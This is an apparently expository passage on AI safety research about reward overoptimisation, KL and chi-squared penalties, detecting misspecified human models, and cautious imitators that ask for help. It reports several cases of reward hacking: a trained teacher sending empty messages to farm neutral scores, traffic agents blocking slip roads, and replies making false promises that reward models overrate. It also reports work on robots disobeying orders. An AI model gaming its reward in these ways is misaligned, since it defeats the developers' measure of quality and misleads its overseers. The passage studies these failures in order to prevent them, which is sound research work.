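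A fixed penalty per token did not work well. Either the teacher found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher learned nothing. The experimenters therefore built a network whose total divergence over the whole conversation could not exceed a set budget, and gradually raised that budget to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the four because its teacher had earned much less reward than the others.

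The 20-nat teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which counted as neutral and scored 0.5 each, and the short exchanges left room for many more replies before the conversation ran out of tokens. The teacher also changed from double to single spacing to fit more in. The 10-nat teacher could not force this outcome, but it used nearly all its nats to make it more likely, with some success.

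Most of the divergence from Mixtral came from the first few empty messages. Once the transcript contained several, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. When the experimenters doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same limit on total divergence, empty messages were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the average divergence per token had halved. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total, because behaviour can change completely even when the divergence per token is low.

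They also had GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the teacher with the larger budget, where the untrained model has a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the untrained model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the untrained model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

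Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who stays silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat teacher is more than 10 nats away from the people who wrote the training text, even though it stays within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. This is a plausible guess, since nobody can compute the divergence from those people directly.

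The experiment does not confirm the theorem. Mixtral is not a Bayesian learner over all programs, no unprecedented event triggered the change, and the resulting behaviour was rude at worst. The theorem also relies on "find the highest-scoring policy" being a short instruction, whereas silence is simple whether or not it scores well. The experiment supports only the claim that an optimiser can stay close to an imitator and still settle into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. The score was also crude, and a developer who read a few transcripts would have corrected it, but the correction could come too late in a setting where one bad message does permanent harm.

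### Enormous errors at almost no distance

Kwa and colleagues found another way the penalty can fail, even if the imitator matches the person perfectly. They prove that when very large errors in the learned score are common enough for the error to be heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the imitator is arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction makes a few enormous errors slightly more common. Let the policy produce responses with an error above $t$ a fraction $c/t$ of the time. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score. If $F(t)$ is the probability of such an error under the imitator, the divergence is at most roughly

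$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{F(t)}.$$

With an exponential tail, $\ln(1/F(t))$ grows in proportion to $t$, so the divergence from the imitator does not approach zero. With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as $t$ rises. The next table uses the heavy-tailed error from the earlier discussion of random errors. In every row, the average score rises by 1 point.

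| Errors the policy favours | How often it produces them | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 5.4% | 0.08 nats |
| Above 100 | 0.5% | 0.02 nats |
| Above 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.003 nats |

The true value does not improve in any of these rows if it is independent of the error. With a standard normal error, by contrast, raising the average by 1 point requires at least 0.5 nats of KL divergence from the imitator. The result applies to language models because the score depends only on the finished text, and the model's choice of tokens fully determines that text.

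The penalty works much better if the true value and the error are independent and both have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value of the best policy then rises without limit as $\lambda$ falls towards zero, provided the true value has no upper limit.

The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence are more likely to both grow, which might still allow good results. They are more worried about developers who cap the divergence at a fixed value. Training could then raise the score by making rare exploits more extreme, and stay under the cap either by using them less often or by giving up ordinary quality. Once the score is large, giving up quality lowers it less than using the exploits less often would.

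The scores of the two reward models tested looked mostly light-tailed. The search did find overrated text, but it was useless to an optimiser under a KL penalty, because Llama 2, the chat model in the test, would produce it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used this text in 1 per cent of responses would diverge from Llama 2 by 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 points. Choosing among Llama 2's ordinary responses would gain far more for the same divergence.

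Putting an upper limit on the score rules out this failure, but limits can create another problem. If a stock-trading agent's reward stopped changing beyond a fixed profit or loss, the agent would have no reason to prefer a bad trade to a ruinous one when both exceeded the loss limit. Limits also do not prevent the switch in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, where the score is already assumed to be between 0 and 1.

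The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails, yet earlier experiments found that language models overoptimise. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in practice the reward model's error depends on the true value, for example because text that exploits a reward model also tends to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human ratings has worked as well as it has.

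### Other measures of closeness

A developer could limit total variation distance instead of KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any event. Cohen and colleagues prove that this limit is much worse for safety than a KL limit. If a system maximises its score within a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that are optimal according to the score. With a limit of 0.01, an assistant could move 1 per cent of its probability to the highest-scoring message, even if a perfect imitator would never send it. Any finite KL limit rules out actions to which the imitator assigns zero probability.

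Chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL. It is

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)} - 1.$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the system's probability of an action and the imitator's. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so it penalises actions that the imitator hardly ever takes far more heavily. One can compare the measures by setting each limit just high enough to permit a 0.01-quantiliser, then calculating the highest probability a system could give to an action that the imitator takes once in a million times, or never.

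| Measure | Limit | Highest probability, if one in a million | Highest probability, if impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for each action | 100 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Chi-squared | 99 | 1% | 0 |
| KL | 4.6 nats | 38% | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.99 | 99% | 99% |

Chi-squared also combines well with the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy. If the root-mean-square error on the imitator's responses is $\varepsilon$, the average error on any other policy's responses is at most

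$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}.$$

If the error $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the chi-squared divergence is 99, the bound is 0.01. The bound needs no assumption about tails or independence, but it needs an accurate estimate of $\varepsilon$, and a test sample can easily miss the rare response with an enormous error.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this idea into a guarantee about the true value. They start from a trusted base policy and assume that the learned score and the true value have a correlation of $r$ over the situations and actions that this policy produces. Let $G$ be a new policy's gain over the base policy, in standard deviations of the base policy's results. Then

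$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{score}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.9, a gain in score of 0.9 at a chi-squared of 1 guarantees a true gain of about 0.5. A gain in score of 2 at a chi-squared of 25 does not guarantee a true gain, because the right-hand side is about $-0.2$. Developers who know $r$ can use the formula to check whether a policy is safely better than the base, but such a policy may not exist.

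The chi-squared in this formula compares how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there, while the usual penalty compares only their choices within each situation. The two measures are the same for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ greatly over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step because its score counted the cost of insulin. Its choices stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Small copying errors compound in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee an improvement.

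They compared the penalties in several simulated tasks, training each policy on a flawed score and then measuring its true reward. In the traffic task, the score was average speed, and without a penalty the controlled cars blocked the slip roads, which let traffic on the motorway move faster. Higher numbers are better in every row of the table, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

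| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on choices | Chi-squared on choices | Chi-squared on situations and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as on choices |

Any penalty was far better than none. Including the situations made a large difference for glucose, while replacing KL with chi-squared usually made a small one. For the chatbot, the gain from chi-squared was smaller than the variation between training runs with KL. The table shows each method at its best penalty strength. A developer who cannot see the true reward would have to guess that strength, although chi-squared worked over a wider range of strengths.

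The InferenceTimePessimism method of Huang and colleagues, which selects among sampled answers, also uses a chi-squared penalty. An answer's probability then rises in proportion to its lead in score, not exponentially. In the refund example, with a chi-squared penalty of strength 10 in their scaling, the false promise appears about 1 per cent of the time. Halving the strength raises this to 2 per cent, and halving it again raises it to 4 per cent.

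Huang and colleagues prove that, at the right strength, the chi-squared penalty falls short of a better policy by at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is one plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the imitator. No method can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of this bound in every problem. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $C = 10$, leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is 0.003, against about 0.02 for well-tuned best-of-$N$. They add that a KL penalty can miss this guarantee at every strength. It can also require far more samples. For scores between 0 and 1 and a strength of 0.05, chi-squared needs on the order of 20 samples, while KL may need on the order of 485 million.

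The practical gains were less clear. With the weakest of four reward models, choosing the best of 8,192 answers (best-of-$N$) lowered a small model's accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6 per cent, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-$N$ slightly outperformed the chi-squared method. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. Yu and colleagues object that a penalty on the whole distribution is too conservative because it discourages every unusual answer equally, including good ones whose scores are accurate.

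That objection applies to any strict limit on distance from the imitator. People can recognise a won chess game or a cured disease even if nobody would have thought of the steps that led to it, and a system that must stay close to human behaviour gives up many such solutions. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation, and expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level at best.

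A stricter measure also doesn't address errors in the imitator, which weaken this kind of training just as they weaken a quantiliser. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose measuring divergence from a different, cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

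## Detecting that the model of the human is wrong

An assistant that asks for help when it is unsure needs a way to detect its uncertainty. Bayesian updating alone is not enough because it only compares hypotheses with one another, which is why the learner in the travel-agent example became almost certain of a wrong probability. A system can also look for signs of error such as behaviour that none of its hypotheses predicts well, orders it cannot interpret, and situations that its learned models disagree about or were not trained on.

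### Behaviour that fits no hypothesis

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a small drone crossing a room where a person is walking. The drone predicts her path with the exponential rule, which assumes that she usually takes the most direct route to a known goal, with $\beta$ describing how reliably she does so. The paper treats $\beta$ as the drone's confidence in its model rather than a fact about her. If she steps around a coffee spill that the drone cannot detect, she is behaving sensibly, but a low $\beta$ is still useful because it makes the drone's predictions suitably cautious.

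The drone keeps a belief over about ten values of $\beta$ and updates it after every step she takes. A simplified version needs only two values and four possible steps of one metre. When the goal is far away, a step to the side leaves her about 1 metre further from it than a step forward would, and a step back leaves her 2 metres further. The exponential rule then gives these probabilities:

| Her next step | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
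|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 99.99% | 26.3% |
| Left | 0.0045% | 25.0% |
| Right | 0.0045% | 25.0% |
| Back | Almost 0 | 23.8% |

Suppose the drone starts with equal belief in the two values. Each step towards the goal multiplies the odds in favour of $\beta = 10$ by about 3.8. After three such steps the odds are 55 to 1, so the drone is 98 per cent confident in its model. Then she steps left, which multiplies the odds by

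$$\frac{0.000045}{0.25} \approx \frac{1}{5{,}500}.$$

The odds are now about 1 to 100, and the drone's confidence has fallen from 98 per cent to 1 per cent in one step.

This also changes the drone's forecast, raising the chance that her next step will be to the left from 0.45 per cent before the sidestep to 25 per cent after it. The drone's planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision is above 1 per cent, so the drone could have passed close by on her left before the sidestep but now has to keep its distance. Between observations, the full system also moves the belief back towards equal weights, so that old evidence counts for less.

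Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the drone that updated $\beta$ with two that kept it fixed, one at 10 and the other at 0.05. All three did about equally well when the walker went straight to a known goal. When she had to avoid the spill, the updating drone stayed further from her than either of the others and still arrived sooner. When she walked to a goal that the drone did not know about, it was several seconds faster than the others but no safer.

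A drone with permanently low confidence wasn't the safest, possibly because a low $\beta$ is itself a definite prediction that she wanders at random. Twenty random one-metre steps would typically take her about 4.5 metres from where she started, but a person walking straight to an unknown goal would cover 20 metres. The low-confidence drone gives that straight walk a probability of less than one in a trillion.

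The system's safety guarantee depends on these forecasts. The system also approximates the risk over a whole path by the highest risk at any one moment. Fisac and colleagues admit that this approximation is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to compensate. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) aims to speed up the inference used in this kind of prediction.

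### Corrections that the robot cannot explain

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to a person's values in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot arm carries a cup from a shelf to a table. Its hypotheses are different weightings of three features: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. A person guides the arm through the movement, and the robot updates a joint belief over the weights and $\beta$. If $\beta$ is low for every weighting, none of the hypotheses explains what she did. The robot can then stop and ask her what she meant, or disregard her input and carry on.

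Twelve people gave demonstrations. When the experimenters asked them to protect the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right feature. When the experimenters asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, it correctly had low confidence in every hypothesis. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed far from the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop.

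A poor fit can also be a false alarm, since it can occur when the robot already has the right feature. When people were asked to keep the cup near the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once and keeping it there. A single demonstration therefore matched the feature poorly. The robot identified the right feature only after combining all twelve demonstrations.

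When someone pushes the arm while it is moving, the robot has too little time for the full calculation, so it measures how efficient the push was. A person who wants the cup lower should push straight down. If her push lowers the cup a little but goes mostly sideways, she probably wanted something else. The robot estimates the probability that one of its features explains the push and scales its learning in proportion, so at 20 per cent it makes a fifth of the usual adjustment.

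In a separate study with 12 participants, this method brought the robot's behaviour closer to the target when people were correcting something the robot could not represent, but made no significant difference when they were correcting something it could. Ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it what the person wanted. Participants noticed less unwanted learning, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at doing the task as they wanted.

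The email assistant could use the same signal. Suppose it has hypotheses only about length and tone, and the representative keeps deleting clients' names from its drafts to protect their privacy. Her edits take effort but barely change the length or tone, so the assistant can detect that its hypotheses leave something out. If she instead deletes whole paragraphs that contain names, the drafts get much shorter, and the assistant may become confident that she likes short emails.

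### Orders that reveal a missing value

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that infers a person's values from her orders and then does whatever is best according to its estimate, even if that means disobeying her. They prove that with a correct human model, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if she sometimes gives bad orders. A robot whose model omits something she cares about may do worse than an obedient one.

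Their method detects such an omission by checking how the robot responds to its first order. The robot uses maximum likelihood, which means it picks the values that make the orders so far as probable as possible. After one order, these are values for which that order was the best choice, if such values exist. The robot should therefore follow almost every first order. If it would refuse one, either the human made a mistake or the robot lacks a feature that would explain her choice.

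Suppose the assistant offers the representative three drafts and scores them only on length and formality. One draft is short and casual, one is long and formal, and the third is exactly halfway between them on both features. She orders the assistant to send the middle draft because only that one mentions the client's warranty. No weighting of length and formality makes that draft the single best choice, because one of the other two always scores at least as well.

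The detection procedure is short.

1. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the experiments.
2. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever received.
3. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts to act on its own estimate of her values. Otherwise it goes on obeying.

Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations where the robot had ten possible actions and the human's values depended on ten features. The procedure improved the robot's results when its model lacked some of the features, and did not worsen them when the model included all ten.

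The test becomes less sensitive as the model includes more features. With one feature, only two of the ten actions can be best, those with the most and the least of it. Orders given for unrelated reasons would then fail the test about 80 per cent of the time. With nine features, each of ten randomly generated actions is almost certain to be best under some weighting, so every order passes. A robot that knew nine of the ten features would never discover the tenth this way. Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, because extra features make the robot more obedient and do no lasting harm. This advice is sensible, but following it makes the test less likely to reveal any feature that is still missing.

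All the evidence comes from simulated people whose mistakes follow the exponential rule. A real person's habits could also make the test give a wrong result, because it accepts any order that some set of values would justify, even if she does not hold them.

### When a robot imitator should hand over control

An imitator can look for signs that it is about to depart from the demonstrator's behaviour, even though it does not infer values. Several extensions of DAgger use such signs to decide whether the imitator or the demonstrator should act.

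*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network alongside the imitator. This network takes the same camera image and predicts whether the imitator's steering will differ from the demonstrator's by more than a set amount. When it predicts that it will, the demonstrator drives, and only these situations receive labels for the next round of training. Zhang and Cho tested the method in a car-racing simulator, with a rule-based controller as the demonstrator. SafeDAgger needed far fewer queries than DAgger, and its imitator completed more laps without crashing and suffered less damage.

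The warning network is also a learned model and can be wrong. Zhang and Cho argue that its task is easier than driving, since it may only have to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one, and that separate training data makes it more robust. Neither advantage helps much on a kind of road missing from both datasets.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, object that a fixed limit on deviation is too strict on an open road and too lax beside a wall. They train several networks on the same task and measure how much their actions vary. Let $\bar a$ be the networks' average action, $\sigma^2$ the variance of their actions and $a^*$ the demonstrator's action. The imitator acts only if

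$$\|\bar a - a^*\|^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2 \le \chi,$$

where the designers choose the limits $\tau$ and $\chi$. Checking the first condition requires the demonstrator's action, so the full rule suits supervised training. An imitator working alone can check only the second.

The experimenters trained ten networks to balance a pendulum. The limit on variance kept the imitator to situations like those in its training data, while the limit on deviation also let it act when it agreed with the demonstrator by chance. They report that using both limits on a simulated running robot made training safer and produced a better imitator. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses this method as its baseline.

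Menda and colleagues treat unfamiliarity as a stand-in for danger. They reason that careful demonstrators avoid dangerous situations, so few appear in the records. This is plausible for a car near a wall but not for the email assistant. The representative handles confidential price lists every day, so networks trained on her records would agree about them, and the assistant would get no warning that a mistake there is especially harmful. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) uses both risk and novelty to decide when to ask, within a set limit on queries. That could help with familiar dangers if the system estimates the risk correctly.

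A more sensitive trigger misses fewer errors but makes the assistant ask more questions. As an invented example, suppose the assistant handles 100 messages a day and would get one wrong.

| Wrong replies that trigger a question | Correct replies that trigger a question | Questions a day | Wrong replies that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | About 6 | One every 10 days |
| 99% | 30% | About 31 | One every 100 days |

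Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a variant that starts asking the demonstrator questions when the predicted error passes one threshold and stops only when it falls below a lower one. The demonstrator answers more questions in total but is interrupted fewer times. They point out that all these experiments used environments that restart, so a missed warning did no permanent harm.

### Uncertain reward models and unfamiliar answers

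A reward model's output does not show how reliable it is. If the model gives two replies the same score, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. That could be because people are evenly divided, or because the model has not learned which reply they prefer. Developers can partly separate the two cases by training several reward models. If all the predictions are near 50 per cent, people probably are divided, but if they range from 10 to 90 per cent, the models have not learned what people prefer.

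Two papers from 2023, now mainly of historical interest, studied such ensembles as a protection against overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues reported that the ensembles help reduce it. Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate exploitation of errors in the score.

One simple method subtracts the standard deviation of the models' scores from their average. The table applies this method to an honest reply and a false promise, using invented scores from five models.

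| Reply | Five scores | Average | Spread | Average minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 5, 4, 5, 6, 5 | 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| False promise, models disagree | 12, 3, 2, 11, 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| False promise, models share an error | 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

The false promise has the higher average score in both cases. With the penalty for disagreement, the honest reply scores higher, but only in the first case.

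Yu and colleagues need only one reward model, because their penalty for best-of-$N$ measures how unfamiliar an answer is. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer at one layer, using a language model's ordinary responses to GSM8K questions. This network predicts the representation well for answers similar to those responses and less well for unusual ones. The system subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest result. Yu and colleagues call this caution because it penalizes the same kind of error that some exploring agents use as a reward for curiosity.

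They tested it on answers from a language model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the system chose from 512 candidates. MATH-500 has harder maths problems than GSM8K, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
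| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 percentage points. The paper also gives a relative gain of 15.5 per cent, but this compares the method's best result at any $N$ with the reward model's result at $N = 512$.

The penalty also helped on unfamiliar kinds of questions, but the system did even better on these without the reward model. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combined method fell from a peak of 18.5 per cent to 11.0 per cent with 512 candidates. The penalty reduced the effect of the reward model's errors but did not eliminate it, and developers without an answer key would not have known to discard the reward model's score.

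Two examples in the paper suggest that format accounts for part of the effect. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required final line. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Larger versions of the second network predicted the representations more accurately but were slightly worse at selecting answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks predicting unusual answers too well.

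All three tests have correct answers, so they do not establish whether a model can tell when it has misjudged what people prefer. A direct test would ask a model to predict which of two replies people will choose and to state its confidence. If the model is well calibrated, people should choose the reply it predicted nine times out of ten when it states 90 per cent confidence, including on subjects missing from its training. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, models often disagreed with human majorities, which shows that there are many errors this confidence estimate could flag, at least on responses chosen to expose known biases.

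### Errors that every hypothesis shares

Suppose each model in an ensemble gives a score equal to the true value plus a shared error $b$ and an error of its own. If their own errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error of the models is

$$b^2 + \sigma^2.$$

Disagreement between the models measures only their spread, $\sigma$. If several models trained on tired raters' judgements overrate reassuring replies by 0.4 on average, with a spread of 0.2, a hundred times as many such ratings would reduce the spread to about 0.02 but leave the average error at 0.4.

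Comparing predictions with the data can expose some errors that disagreement does not. In the travel-agent example, the learner's favoured hypothesis predicts about 67 vegetarian requests in 100, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The agent made 55, which is suspicious because it is about 2.5 standard deviations too low. If half of 10,000 recommendations were vegetarian, the gap would be 35 standard deviations. A learner that checked its favoured hypothesis in this way would find the error, even though none of the other hypotheses it considered did better.

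This check fails when a wrong explanation fits the data well, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that behaviour alone can never rule out every such explanation. More varied observations help in milder cases, such as the confusion between the laptop and the person's body, which disappeared when the movement started somewhere else. Bobu and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as the robot considers more hypotheses, because any single demonstration will usually fit at least one of them. The robot may need many different demonstrations to show that no hypothesis explains them all.

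High confidence on familiar data can be equally misleading. Ten driving networks trained on the same recordings might all learn to brake only when the dashboard light comes on. They would agree with one another, and a pedestrian on an ordinary road would look familiar to them, so checks for disagreement or unfamiliar data would not reveal that the car was not going to brake.

Likewise, a warning signal that works on 10,000 ordinary messages may still fail on letters from lawyers if the sample contained none.

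To find a shared error, developers need information that the error doesn't affect. Rested raters could judge some of the same replies as tired raters, and a consistent difference of 0.4 would show up after a few hundred comparisons. The representative's phone records could show that she had already settled the matters she seemed to be ignoring. In both cases, someone has to suspect the error before they know what information to collect.

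## Imitators that act only when sure and otherwise ask

If one of a system's hypotheses is true, the system can use disagreement between them to avoid mistakes, because whenever a wrong hypothesis would cause one, the true hypothesis predicts something else. Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the hypotheses share. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that assumes one hypothesis is true and uses disagreement to decide when to ask for help. It acts alone only as far as its credible hypotheses agree, and otherwise makes a query, which leaves the choice to the demonstrator. Unlike DAgger, it learns during a single run that never resets.

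### How the imitator chooses

The designers set a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At every step the imitator does the following.

1. It ranks its hypotheses about the representative by posterior weight.
2. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives.
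4. It acts with those probabilities. If the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and it uses the remainder to ask her.
5. If it asked, her choice takes effect and the imitator updates the weights. Its own actions are no evidence about her, so it ignores them.

Suppose a client complains about a late delivery, and the assistant has three hypotheses with weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.05$ it keeps the second, because 0.09 is more than $0.05 \times 0.99$, and drops the third, because 0.01 is less than $0.05 \times 1$.

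| | Apologise | Forward to shipping | Offer a discount | Ask her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis with weight 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis with weight 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| Hypothesis with weight 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Assistant, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Assistant, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the three hypotheses and offer a discount 3.6 per cent of the time. This imitator never offers a discount on its own, because its leading hypothesis assigns that action zero probability. But if the third hypothesis is true, the assistant with $\alpha = 0.05$ will apologise 60 per cent of the time in a situation where she never would. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.005 prevents that, but the assistant then asks her about nine complaints in ten.

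### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees need realisability, so let $w$ be the prior weight of the true demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true hypothesis stays in the kept set for ever with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

The true hypothesis can drop out of the set only if its posterior weight falls below $\alpha$. Because the data come from this hypothesis, the reciprocal of its weight does not rise on average. The reciprocal starts at $1/w$, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a hundred million, the true hypothesis stays in the set with probability at least 99 per cent.

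The next theorem limits the questions. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of a query at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Disagreement cannot last, because her answers keep lowering the weight of hypotheses that predict her badly. The power is three, rather than the two that ordinary prediction would give, because the imitator collects evidence only when it asks, which it does with probability $\theta_t$.

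A finite sum of cubes means queries become rare, but it does not limit their total number. For example, if the query probability fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the assistant would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and would never stop asking.

The last theorem concerns bad events. While the true hypothesis is in the set, the assistant's own probability of taking any action is no higher than the representative's. Queries add at most $\theta_t$ times her probability, so the total probability of the action is at most $(1 + \theta_t)$ times hers. If the second hypothesis in the table is true, she forwards the complaint 10 per cent of the time. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a complaint is forwarded 13 per cent of the time, including when the assistant asks and she forwards it herself.

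An action that she would never take therefore has no chance of happening, provided the truth is in the set. Rare events have much weaker protection, because the factors $1 + \theta_t$ multiply over a run. The limit on the cubes still allows the query probabilities to add up to $t^{2/3}s^{1/3}$ after $t$ steps. If she would cause some bad event with a very small probability $p$, the theorem limits its probability under the imitator to roughly

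$$\frac{t^2 s}{(\ln 1/p)^3}.$$

This bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires $p$ to be less than $e^{-t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}$. In a very favourable case with three actions, a prior weight of one-half on the truth, $\alpha = 0.005$ and 1,000 steps, $s$ is 1.44 billion. The theorem then gives no protection against any event that she would cause with a probability above about one in $10^{49{,}000}$, which includes a disaster that she would cause once in a billion runs. In an online discussion of the work, Cohen said he was 75 per cent confident that the looseness came from the method of proof and not from the algorithm.

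The theorem improves on the earlier bounds for copying in one respect, since it sets no maximum on how bad an event can be. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that people arrange their affairs so that the worst events are the least likely. Raising one event's probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent should then cause far more concern than raising another's from 1 to 2 per cent. The two increases are almost the same size, so a bound on average loss that assumes a fixed maximum loss does not distinguish between them.

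The theorem also requires that the world respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. A client who trusts a message less because an assistant wrote it would break this condition.

### Half a million hypotheses about a travel agent

The paper's simulation is useful because the proofs establish little about ordinary performance. It extends the earlier example of the travel agent to three clients and four restaurant features. Each feature has three possible probabilities for each client, which gives $3^{12}$, or 531,441, hypotheses. A client quits once the recommendations so far favour some other pattern over the right one by more than 100 to 1. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time the agent's team picks a restaurant without one.

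With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average in runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Clients want a recommendation in about three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 per cent of the recommendations.

The imitator was still very cautious a thousand steps into one of these runs. The hypotheses it had kept gave one recommendation for the second client probabilities from 11 to 44 per cent. The true probability was 22 per cent, but the imitator used the lowest estimate, 11 per cent.

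The theorem's limit on queries is too loose to be useful here. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, it limits the sum of cubes to about $2 \times 10^{50}$, while an imitator that asked at every step would reach only 32,768. The algorithm did far better than this guarantee, but the conditions were easy. The true agent was on the list, and a few dozen answers were enough to identify the wrong hypotheses because none of them predicted her well until a critical moment and then failed.

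### A safer reference for optimisation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues want to use the cautious imitator as the reference policy in training with a KL penalty, because an optimiser can exploit the errors of an ordinary Bayesian imitator. Write $\mu$ for the true demonstrator, $\nu_\alpha$ for the cautious imitator's probabilities and $\pi$ for the system in training. If the truth is in the kept set, $\nu_\alpha(a) \le \mu(a)$ for every action, and so

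$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\nu_\alpha(a)} \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

That is the whole proof. A system within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 10 nats of the person.

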